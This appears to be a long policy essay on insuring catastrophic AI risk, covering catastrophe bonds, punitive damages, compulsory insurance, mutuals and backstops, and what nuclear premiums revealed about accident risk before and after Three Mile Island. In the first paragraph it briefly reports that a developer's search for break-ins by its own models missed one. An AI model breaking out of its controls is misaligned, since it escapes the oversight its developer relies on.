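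Leung and colleagues think AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because there is no accepted trigger of this kind. An outage at a model provider, or its withdrawal of a faulty model, may have little relation to what insured businesses lose. Much of the evidence would also come from the developer's own logs, and the developer could miss a trigger event, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one. If the trigger were an industry-wide loss total, someone would have to decide which losses AI caused. Including or excluding a single event like the $6.3 billion Binance theft could determine whether investors lose everything.

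The AI Frontiers proposal would reward safety by adding a surcharge to each developer's coupon, based on an independent score called a Catastrophic Risk Index. If the surcharge ranged from zero to four percentage points, the least safe developer would pay $4 million a year more than the safest on a $100 million bond, which is trivial for a large developer. But a poor score might embarrass a developer or worry its customers, and developers would have to publish risk measures and accept outside audits to make the bonds investable. These effects seem likely to matter more than the surcharge, unless the bonds become much larger.

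AI Frontiers suggests that an industry consortium or standards body could produce the index by combining the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. But METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and an index built on the same evidence would have the same weakness. AI Frontiers compares the index to credit ratings. Bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. It would be safer for investors or a public levy to fund the index.

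The likely buyers are hedge funds and funds that specialize in insurance risk. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably also cause AI company shares to fall. Investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost of those bets. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest a higher risk than developers had assumed. The bonds could also fail to sell because investors didn't understand the trigger.

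*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more sceptical of catastrophe bonds. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because fully funding cover in advance is expensive. Investors also won't buy them until someone has assessed the risk, so the bonds can't replace the audits and standards that insurers lack.

### Developers that could not pay

All these instruments leave out the largest harms. A developer with $131 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $131 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the damage it might cause. Once the potential damages are enough to bankrupt it, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get. Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

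The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to collect for such harms before they happen. When a developer causes a smaller harm that is linked to a catastrophic risk, a court would award punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation. In simplified form, the amount would be

punitive damages = expected catastrophic harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident

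Suppose a deployment has a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so its expected catastrophic harm is $10 million. If the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, making the developer pay $1 billion in damages after that accident would give it an expected liability of $10 million before it deploys, equal to the expected catastrophic harm.

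The method works only if smaller accidents happen often enough. If the chance of a smaller accident were only one in 100,000, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which nobody could collect. Weil accepts this limit in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, writing that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots".

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a risk, but replies that damages should depend heavily on how much the steps that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. This test is right in principle, but a court would find it very hard to apply.

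The court would also need to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. In the example, a jury that put it at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would award $10 billion. Weil's proposal shifts this estimate from insurers to the courts, where the parties would at least have to argue about it in public. But their experts would have no more data than an actuary has.

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers this approach to proposals that let developers choose among licensed private auditors. An insurer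 loses its own capital if it misjudges a developer, whereas an auditor that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient.

Compulsory insurance does little unless companies are legally liable for harm, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticized a draft state report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks.

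*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that strict liability could leave people worse off, even though it makes AI somewhat safer, if it greatly increases duplicate insurance. Many injured people already have health insurance, so a company's liability cover often insures the same injury a second time, and customers pay for both through higher prices. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and much weaker for a catastrophe large enough to overwhelm the victims' own insurers.

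Other critics want liability to play a smaller part. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* because he thinks liability addresses the main policy problem directly.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout also wants compulsory insurance, but mainly to create an insurer that will study and reduce the risk. He warns that a poorly designed mandate would achieve very little. If the law required many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes. They would compete to cover the remaining risks and wait for claims to learn whether their prices were right.

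Trout's preferred mandate applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, systemic failures of widely used AI agents, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million, so the mandate would require nearly seven times as much. At a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would sell that much at any price.

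The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent companies. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive has the same weakness as a coal company's self-bond, because its money comes from the company whose failure it is supposed to cover. As a subsidiary, it also lacks the authority to make its parent stop a deployment.

With captives barred and ordinary insurers unwilling, someone would have to create a new insurer. Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. The US nuclear industry has both: American Nuclear Insurers is the joint body and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is the mutual. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members,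 which would ease the shortage of expertise outside the AI companies. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that US law already exempts insurers from much federal antitrust law, although a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer that wanted to join.

The $2 billion is small compared with the $100 billion scenario and the assets of the largest developers. For a company as rich as Anthropic, the mandate adds little money for victims, so nearly all its value has to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

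Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe frontier developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes that this would be difficult, but replies that an insurer can refuse cover until a developer adopts specific safeguards, and that even crude prices based on the scale of a company's operations would discourage excessive deployment. The reply about safeguards is better because, although scale is a sensible guide to losses from widely used products, a developer's most dangerous model could be one that only its own staff can use.

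A monopoly insurer might also keep industry standards low to save money if developers are liable only when they fall below those standards. Trout therefore favours strict liability, as Weil does, but they disagree about how much developers should owe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a cap, while Weil's punitive damages would greatly increase the amount. A cap makes the risk easier to insure. Trout expects a high enough cap to do little harm to safety, because he thinks the threat of a still larger loss would hardly make developers and insurers more careful. If he is wrong, the cap would weaken the incentive to prevent the worst harms.

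### Paying after the loss

A mutual insurer can correct its prices later, which helps when nobody knows the right price at the start. If it has charged too much, it returns the surplus to its members. If it has charged too little, it can collect a further premium after a loss, provided its rules allow it.

Suppose five developers each pay $40 million a year into a mutual. After five years it has $1 billion, and then one member causes a $2 billion loss. The mutual charges each member another $200 million to cover the rest. The members don't need to know the probability of the loss at the start, because they pay half the cost after the loss occurs.

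They still have to agree in advance on how to divide the bill. Equal shares would overcharge the safer members, but unequal shares require somebody to judge who is safer. Members must also still be able to pay after the disaster. If the loss bankrupts the member that caused it, the other four owe $250 million each. If a common fault causes a $2 billion loss at all five, the mutual is short by $9 billion, or $1.8 billion for each member, just when investors may be abandoning the whole industry. Premiums collected after a loss therefore carry credit risk, and that risk is high when the five members are similar companies.

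The US nuclear industry relies on a promise to pay after an accident for most of its accident cover. Private insurers provide about $500 million, and after a larger accident the industry would collectively owe about $13 billion, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That bill would be spread over more than 90 reactors. Five AI developers splitting the same bill equally would owe $2.6 billion each.

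Sharing the bill weakens each member's incentive to be careful, since in the five-member example a reckless developer pays only a fifth of what the mutual has to collect. But it also gives the other four members a strong reason to inspect that developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that mutuals have the best record of combining oversight with lasting financial protection. It also describes a proposal to make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owes.

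### The government as the last layer

Losses that the industry cannot pay fall on the government whether or not it has agreed to cover them, because it can hardly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal backstop would settle the terms beforehand. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs US nuclear accidents, the government is the backstop after private insurers and the industry. If the same layers applied to the $100 billion AI scenario, private insurers would pay $0.5 billion, developers $13 billion and the government the remaining $86.5 billion.

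CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a backstop but introduce it in stages, since without loss data it would be "authorized in the dark". The law would have to define which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and which official certifies the event. CSIS points to the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides settled only in 2024.

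CSIS also argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. The government would pay nothing in that case, but a free guarantee is still a subsidy and can encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme has had this effect, and contrasts it with the nuclear scheme, which has earned the government modest revenue.

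Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would have the government charge developers a fee for insuring them, as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages. The fees would help fund safety research through quadratic financing, in which public money adds most to projects that many developers support. Under the standard formula, a project that gets $1 million from each of four developers receives another $12 million in public money, while one that gets $4 million from a single developer receives none. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help the government set the fee, but says they need considerable work first.

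The terrorism programme has another feature that AI policy could copy more cheaply. Insurers pay a deductible after an attack, and the government pays most of the losses above it. If total insured losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance. These surcharges are also premiums charged after the event, but businesses across the economy pay them. Since 2017, most insurers in the programme have also had to estimate each year what a hypothetical attack described by the Treasury would cost them.

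Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that insurers estimate the losses from hypothetical AI catastrophes, as they already do for terrorism. In the 2026 terrorism scenario, attackers crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and the time needed to restore service, and each insurer works out what it, other insurers and the government would pay. An earlier scenario involving nuclear plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and more than 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

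The exercise estimates the loss from a given event, not its probability. A regulator needs that estimate to size a deposit, a mandatory limit or a layer of a backstop, though it would be a poor basis for a premium. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, which would make it much harder to describe than a plane crash, but they argue that insurers already estimate losses from cyberattacks and disease, whatever the cause. In a modest first scenario, one widely used model could give wrong answers for a week before anyone noticed. To estimate their losses, insurers would first have to ask policyholders which models they use.

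## What nuclear premiums revealed before and after Three Mile Island

An analyst can estimate the probability of a loss from an insurance premium by removing the loadings and dividing the rest by the size of the loss. The result, called the premium-implied probability, is the chance of a loss at which the insurer would break even. Researchers have calculated it for US nuclear reactors. Insurers had covered these reactors for two decades without a serious accident affecting the public when, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and part of its core melted.

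### Setting a price without accidents

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and they soon asked insurers for liability limits of $50 million to $100 million. Insurers then regarded even a $10 million limit as "a major operation", according to Butler's 1959 actuarial paper, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*. The world market could probably have supplied no more than $20 million for one risk.

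In spring 1956, insurers formed two liability pools, one for companies owned by shareholders and one for mutuals. Together they had 246 members by 1959 and could cover $60 million per reactor. Members agreed to insure nuclear facilities only through the pools. They also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary liability policies, so that no insurer would have to pay twice for the same accident. Earlier American pools had let members choose which risks to hand over, and those pools had lost money.

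The $60 million available from the pools was still very little compared with the damage a reactor accident might cause. A 1957 government study estimated that a complete meltdown could cause anywhere from $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, required large power reactors to have financial protection equal to all the liability insurance available, which in practice their operators bought from the pools. The government added $500 million in cover, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. This protection extended to anyone who might be liable, including the reactor's designers and suppliers.

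The pools had no record of accidents to base prices on, and Butler admitted that rating reactors was largely a matter of "flying by the seat of your pants". Some experts declined to estimate the chance of a serious accident at a large reactor, while others put it between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year.

The pools' committees studied how insurers priced cover for suspension bridges and ocean liners, which are also very valuable and rarely destroyed, but drew no firm conclusion. They also looked at what banks charged for stand-by loans, which are promises to lend later. The fee was 0.25% to 0.5% a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. The pools' own quotes for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 to $364,000.

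Insurers set the price of the first million dollars of cover from five features of the reactor: its type, use, power, location and containment. They priced each further million as a percentage of the first, using a fixed scale. The percentage was 50% for each of the next four million and fell gradually to 2.5% for each million above $40 million. For power reactors, each million cost at least $1,000.

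The highest quote was $56,000 for the first $1 million of coverage, or $364,000 for the full $60 million under the scale. About 70% of the premium was available for claims, so the pools would have broken even on that reactor if it caused a $60 million loss once every 235 years. That rate is more than 400 times the most pessimistic expert figure.

The pools could charge so much partly because they promised to put the claims money in a fund and refund whatever was unspent after ten years. Insurers had designed this plan to avoid tax on their reserves, but Butler pointed out that it would also correct any overcharging. In 1968, McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* reported liability losses of only about $112,000, against almost $12 million set aside to pay them. The pools had refunded about 99% of the claims money collected in each of their first two years. Even then, McClure wrote,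 they did not know whether their premiums were about right.

### Denenberg's 1 in 1,700

In 1973, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Herbert Denenberg, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant and used the pools' prices to estimate the chance of an accident. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) explains the method and applies it to every layer of cover.

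Each million dollars of cover pays only if the damage exceeds all the millions below it, so its price is a rough guide to the chance of damage that large. The pools then offered $95 million of cover, and each million above $40 million cost $1,000. Denenberg deducted 42% for expenses, which left $580 for claims:

$580 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year

(Wood's text misprints this as 0.0058, but the accompanying table has the right figure.) The same calculation for a typical reactor gives:

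| Layer of cover | Price per $1 million | Left for claims | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | $18,850 | 1 in 53 |
| $1 million to $5 million | $16,250 | $9,425 | 1 in 106 |
| $5 million to $10 million | $6,500 | $3,770 | 1 in 265 |
| $10 million to $20 million | $3,250 | $1,885 | 1 in 530 |
| $20 million to $40 million | $1,625 | $943 | 1 in 1,060 |
| $40 million to $95 million | $1,000 | $580 | 1 in 1,700 |

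The prices follow the scale that the pools were already using in the 1950s (50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the first million's price), rather than a careful estimate of how much rarer the larger accidents are. The next step, 2.5%, would have been about $813, below the pools' minimum, so the price was $1,000. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 therefore comes from a minimum charge that applied to every power reactor, however safe.

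The minimum premium may not have reflected the danger at all. Wood reports that the pools' general manager said no company would tie up its resources for less. McClure had written that insurers needed a meaningful return on such high limits even if the hazard was "so remote as to be non-existent". The minimum was 0.1% of the limit, less than half of what a bank charged its best customers for a stand-by loan.

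### One accident in about 500 reactor-years

The accident at Three Mile Island did little damage outside the plant, and claims from the public were settled for $25 million. That amount falls in the layer from $20 million to $40 million, where premiums implied a 1 in 1,060 chance of such a loss per reactor-year.

The government's main estimate came from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts listed the failures that could start an accident, traced what might follow from each, and estimated the probability of each outcome. Wood calculated that the study implied one accident this costly every 33,000 reactor-years, but one happened after about 500. Wood concluded that the insurers had been wrong by a factor of about two and the government by a factor of about 66.

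The accident is strong evidence against the Safety Study. If the study's figure had been right, the chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5%, compared with about 38% if the figure implied by premiums had been right.

It is much weaker evidence that insurers knew the true rate. A rate of 1 in 5,000 would still have given a 10% chance of an accident by then. An analyst could also have done as well without the premiums, since the uniform prior described earlier gives an estimate of 1 in 500 after 500 accident-free reactor-years.

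Wood stated that the inference assumes insurers earn no more than normal profits and charge nothing extra for bearing risk. Wood doubted the second assumption because the price stayed flat above $40 million, although larger accidents should be less likely. If part of that price was a charge for bearing risk, insurers put the chance of a large accident below 1 in 1,700.

### Using the whole premium

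The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Chernick, Fairley and colleagues to study insurance for the cost of closing down reactors, including those closed by an accident. For this they needed the probability of an accident. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (1981) bases one of its estimates on the premiums of existing nuclear insurers.

They rejected Denenberg's use of the top layer because the law required operators to buy all the liability cover available. When every customer has to buy every layer, only the total price matters to the insurer. In Denenberg's example, the pools could have added $55,000 to the price of the first million and charged nothing for cover above $40 million. The pools would have had the same customers, income and risk, but Denenberg's method would have put the chance of damage above $40 million at zero.

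Chernick and colleagues started instead from the whole premium:

R = E[L] × A ÷ (1 − N)

R is the premium for one reactor-year, E[L] is the expected loss, and N is the share of the premium that goes to expenses. A covers everything else that makes the premium differ from the expected loss, such as investment income, refunds and any charge for bearing risk. If these cancel out, A is 1.

Because rare large accidents account for most of the expected loss, they wrote it as

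E[L] = S × P ÷ F

where S is what a large accident costs the insurer, P is its yearly probability, and F is the share of expected losses that comes from large accidents. Combining the two equations gives

P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)

For liability cover in 1981, the average premium was $380,000. They took N as 30% and F as 99%, and assumed that a large accident would cost the pools between $25 million and the policy limit of $160 million. If smaller accidents in that range are more common, the average cost is about $73 million. With A equal to 1,

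P = $380,000 × 0.99 × 0.70 ÷ $73 million = 0.0036, or about 1 in 277

If all costs in the range are equally likely, S is $92.5 million and P is about 1 in 350.

Estimating A took more judgement. The pools could invest premiums at 11.5% interest for about two and a half years before paying claims, which let them charge about a quarter less. The promise of refunds after ten years raised premiums by an amount that depended on how likely the fund was to survive that long. Together, these two effects put A between 0.79 and 1.16.

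After similar work on the insurance that covers damage to the reactors themselves, the researchers concluded that the commercial pools' prices implied a large accident about once in 400 reactor-years, with estimates ranging from 1 in 200 to 1 in 750. The Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000, which would justify a liability premium of about $12,700 instead of $380,000 under the same kind of formula.

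Chernick and colleagues gave four possible reasons for the gap. The Safety Study's estimate could have been too low, insurers could have relied on different information, the premium formula could have left something out, or the two figures could describe different events. A core melt may cost the public little, and the settlement at Three Mile Island may have included costs outside the Safety Study's scope. This last possibility also weakens Wood's comparison.

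The formula's accuracy depends on how well the loadings are estimated. Chernick and colleagues added no separate charge for bearing risk, because even a total loss at one plant would have cost US insurers only about 4% of a year's profits after reinsurance. But if the pools charged as much for ambiguous, correlated losses as the actuaries in Hogarth and Kunreuther's survey, the expected loss would be 36% of the premium instead of 70%, and the implied probability would fall from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 780.

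The problem was worse for utility-owned insurers, because they could demand more money from their members after an accident. Outsiders didn't know how much these insurers planned to rely on that, so the probabilities implied by their premiums spanned wide ranges. The range was 1 in 277 to 1 in 2,173 for one that covered damage to reactors, and 1 in 64 to 1 in 757 for another that paid for replacement electricity.

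### Were the insurers forecasting?

Trout cites the 1 in 400 figure as a sign of insurers' long-run accuracy before Three Mile Island, and adds that a 1992 study of the accident record found insurers closer to the truth than the government. But the premiums behind the figure date from 1981, two years after the accident, so they can't have forecast it. The figure also takes two inputs from the accident, the $25 million lower bound for a large loss and the 99% value of F. F is that high because all other reactor liability claims had cost the pools less than $350,000.

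The prices Denenberg reported in 1973 allow a fairer test. The layers add up to a premium of $250,000 for $95 million of cover. If 70% was available for claims and a large accident cost $60 million on average, halfway between $25 million and the limit, Chernick's formula with A equal to 1 gives a probability of a large accident of about 1 in 350. That supports Trout, because insurers were already charging this much before the accident. However, the calculation still uses hindsight for the $25 million and the 99%, and most of the price came from a scale the pools improvised in the 1950s.

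The Three Mile Island accident did not change prices much at first. Extending the 1973 scale to $160 million of cover would have produced a premium of $315,000, compared with the 1981 average of $380,000. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for one typical reactor and the second is an average across many.

According to Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), the average premium was about $800,000 by 1987, although the limit was still $160 million. They allowed 60% of the premium for administration and assumed that a serious accident would cost insurers $35 million, which implied that the yearly chance of one was about 0.9%, or 1 in 110. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then estimated the chance of a core melt at 0.03%. Dubin and Rothwell thought that the insurance was extremely expensive to run, that insurers saw far more danger than the regulator did,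 or both. It is hard to attribute the price rise to the 1979 accident, because most of it came after 1981 and liability insurance of all kinds became much more expensive in the United States in the mid-1980s.

| Premium used | Event | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top layer, 1973 (Denenberg) | Damage above $40 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Layer containing $25 million, 1973 (Wood) | Damage above about $20 million | 1 in 1,060 |
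| Whole premium, 1981 (Chernick and colleagues) | Large accident | About 1 in 400 |
| Whole premium, 1987 (Dubin and Rothwell) | Accident costing about $35 million | About 1 in 110 |

The figures differ by a factor of about 15. Higher prices and differences in the event explain some of the gap, but much of it comes from which part of the premium the analyst used and what they assumed about expenses and the size of a loss.

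### Which reactors to count

The accident record that might settle the matter also depends on judgement. Chernick and colleagues counted US experience up to February 1981 in three ways, looking for accidents that had closed a reactor for good:

| Reactors counted | Reactor-years | Accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 large light-water reactors | 416 | 1 | 1 in 416 |
| All 73 light-water reactors | 517 | 1 | 1 in 517 |
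| All 79 commercial power reactors | 539 | 2 | 1 in 270 |

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, are the standard American type. Including six reactors of other designs added only 22 reactor-years, but it also added a second accident, at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. This nearly doubled the estimated accident rate, to 1 in 270 reactor-years. Chernick and colleagues doubted that the higher rate applied to ordinary power reactors and did not use it. Their decision seems right, but a less careful analyst could have picked whichever count best matched the premiums.

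The number of reactor-years before the accident also depends on when the count starts. Chernick and colleagues counted from the start of commercial operation, and light-water reactors were adding about six reactor-years a month. On that basis, the accident came after roughly 400 reactor-years rather than Wood's 500.

Having only one accident to work from matters more than any of these choices. With one accident in 517 reactor-years, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Every rate implied by premiums in the earlier table falls within that range, and the Safety Study's figure for a core melt is right at its edge.

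The later record makes the insurers' premiums look too high. Since Three Mile Island, the United States has run roughly 100 reactors for 45 years without another core melt, so its record is now close to one in 5,000 reactor-years. At a constant rate of 1 in 400, about 11 more accidents would have been expected by now. This doesn't prove that the premiums were too high at the time, because reactors became safer after 1979, partly through what the industry learned from the accident. But an insurer that kept using the 1 in 400 rate would have greatly overestimated the later risk.

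### One committee and a low limit

Nuclear premiums reflected a single opinion, not the combined judgement of many competing firms that a market price can provide. McClure describes committees from the two insurance rating bureaus sitting together to set the premiums, and the two pools, with 246 member companies, charged identical rates. No rival pool could win customers by undercutting a price that was too high, and the promise of refunds made overcharging less painful for customers.

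Wood thought the pools had ample opportunity to collude, but individual members could have offered more cover at the pools' rates, and there was no sign that anyone pressured them not to. It would also have been hard to show that profits were excessive, because nobody knew how much to expect in claims.

The low limits on cover are a more serious problem for anyone interested in catastrophes. In 1981 the pools could lose at most $160 million to liability claims from a reactor, so their premiums don't show how far losses could exceed that amount. Wood points out that the pools' refusal to sell more cover is ambiguous. They might have thought larger accidents likely, or they might equally have thought them very unlikely but been unable to spread such a large loss or to collect enough in premiums before an early accident. According to Trout, the pools' maximum cover has not grown substantially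 since 1957, adjusted for inflation.

Wood nevertheless thought it rash to keep overriding private insurers' judgement when the government's estimates had been so much worse. Price-Anderson rested on the belief that these insurers exaggerated the nuclear risk. Three Mile Island justified distrust of the Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had withdrawn as an official document by the time Wood wrote. But the accident gave much less reason to trust the insurers about accidents above their limit, on which they had never risked any money.

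### Did safer plants pay less?

Premiums might still show which plants are more dangerous, even if their overall level is a poor estimate of the risk. By 1987, insurers adjusted each reactor's premium by an Engineering Rating Factor after its first two years of operation. According to Dubin and Rothwell, the factor was based on radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and the integrity of the containment. It could cut a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. Based on the average premium of $800,000, the safest plants would have paid $640,000 and the worst $1.04 million.

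Trout reports that the factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports on plants and with a safety index that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations usually keeps private. Some of the correlation with the regulator's reports is automatic, because regulatory performance is one of the factor's inputs. The correlation with the private index is better evidence that insurers could tell good plants from bad ones, although the index may draw on some of the same incidents.

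Insurers can rank plants correctly more easily than they can price the difference between them. The worst plants paid about 1.6 times as much in premiums as the safest. But Dubin and Rothwell cite engineering studies of individual plants in which the estimated yearly chance of a core melt runs from 0.0002% to 0.1%, a 500-fold range. Analysts' differing methods may explain much of that range, but probably not enough to reduce it to 1.6-fold.

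A plant's surroundings affected its premium more than its safety rating did. In 1981 liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000. Chernick and colleagues thought they varied mainly because an accident near a city would cost more, not because it was more likely. A higher premium therefore often reflected a larger nearby population rather than a more dangerous reactor.

The discount was also too small to pay for much safety equipment. After Three Mile Island, regulators required each plant to have a computer display of important safety data for its operators. These systems cost from under $1 million to $20 million. A utility that earned the full 20% discount saved $160,000 a year, so a $10 million system would have taken more than 60 years to pay for itself through lower premiums.

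## Whether AI premiums can signal danger before a major loss

Six years before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear insurers were charging as if serious accidents were far more likely than the government's analysts would soon estimate, although much of that price came from a minimum charge. AI premiums might give a similar warning. If one developer's premium suddenly tripled, customers, investors and regulators could ask why while there was still time to act. The argument for relying on such a warning has five steps:

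1. Insurers can learn something about how dangerous an AI system is.
2. They lose money if they underestimate the danger.
3. They therefore charge more for dangerous systems than for safe ones.
4. Outsiders can see the prices and work out the danger from them.
5. Somebody acts on that information.

A premium can warn outsiders about a dangerous model only if the insurer recognizes the danger, reflects it in the price, and makes that price public. An insurer that knows a model is dangerous but quotes privately warns only its customer. If insurers publish prices based on revenue, outsiders learn only how large each developer is.

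### What cyber insurers learned about their customers

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss expanding cyber insurance. The government hoped insurers would use claims data to learn which security measures worked, then give discounts to firms that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that this didn't happen. Insurers relied on questionnaires, despite the unreliable answers described earlier, because inspecting a large company's computer systems takes time and expertise. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security paid much the same as before.

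Competition discouraged closer inspection. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light. Insurers also learned less than they could have from their own claims, because the lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the report. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI insurers, because experts don't agree on what makes an AI system safe. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

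Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). He also points out that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor. An adviser at the risk-modelling firm CyberCube told Cybersecurity Dive that well-prepared companies can now get broader cover and better terms. FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* cites a University of California, Berkeley, study of healthcare in which 80% of respondents had added controls, staff or audits to qualify for cover or reduce premiums. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh interviewed and observed people in the industry and found insurers' risk-management services "largely symbolic". Both findings can be true, because a hospital can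 add controls to satisfy its insurer without becoming much harder to hack.

Requiring a safeguard as a condition of cover is also different from pricing it. If every insured firm has to use multi-factor authentication, outsiders can't learn from the premiums which firms use it well.

Trout's other reply is that crude prices can still restrain the scale of activity. Suppose an insurer charges $100 for every AI agent a company deploys, however safe the agent is. A company that doubles its deployments pays twice as much, so it has a reason to deploy fewer. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance, particularly if competition is pushing developers to deploy too fast, but it doesn't support using premiums as a warning. The premium depends only on the number of agents, so a careless company with 1,000 agents would pay the same as a careful one.

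So far, AI insurers have little private knowledge to reflect in their prices. CSIS reports that when the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Frontier developers now restrict access to some of their strongest models. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

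A mutual that borrowed engineers from the developers, as Trout proposes, might learn more. Its premiums would be most useful when its inspectors had seen something that outsiders hadn't. If an insurer only converts published test results into a price, a regulator would do better to read the results directly.

### Losses that never reach the insurer

Weil prefers insurers to private auditors because insurers pay for their own mistakes. A developer's customers would discipline it less effectively, since much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on third parties. But an insurer has an incentive to assess only the losses it expects to pay.

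Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe (both invented). Its policy has a $500 million limit:

| | Total expected harm a year | Insurer's expected payment | Payment if the policy excludes catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $101 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe twice as likely | $201 million | $2 million | $1 million |
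| Catastrophe ten times as large | $1,001 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |

When the catastrophe becomes twice as likely, expected harm almost doubles but the insurer's expected payment rises by only a third. When the catastrophe becomes ten times as large, the insurer's payment doesn't change. An insurer that excludes catastrophes has no reason to adjust its price in either case.

When a developer insures itself through a captive, a subsidiary it owns, the market no longer prices even the losses below the policy limit. CSIS notes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored setting up captives. A developer could double or halve the premium it pays its captive without any outside investor changing their view of the risk. Trout adds that a captive can withstand a rating downgrade because it doesn't need to attract other customers.

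Insurers can be judgment-proof too. The owners of an insurer with $1 billion of capital lose the same amount whether an AI failure costs it $5 billion or $50 billion, so they gain nothing by charging for the difference. Expecting a bailout further weakens their incentive to price extreme losses, and AI insurers could reasonably hope for a government programme like the one for terrorism.

Premiums cannot reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. An insurer interested only in its own finances would charge the same whether it thought the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten.

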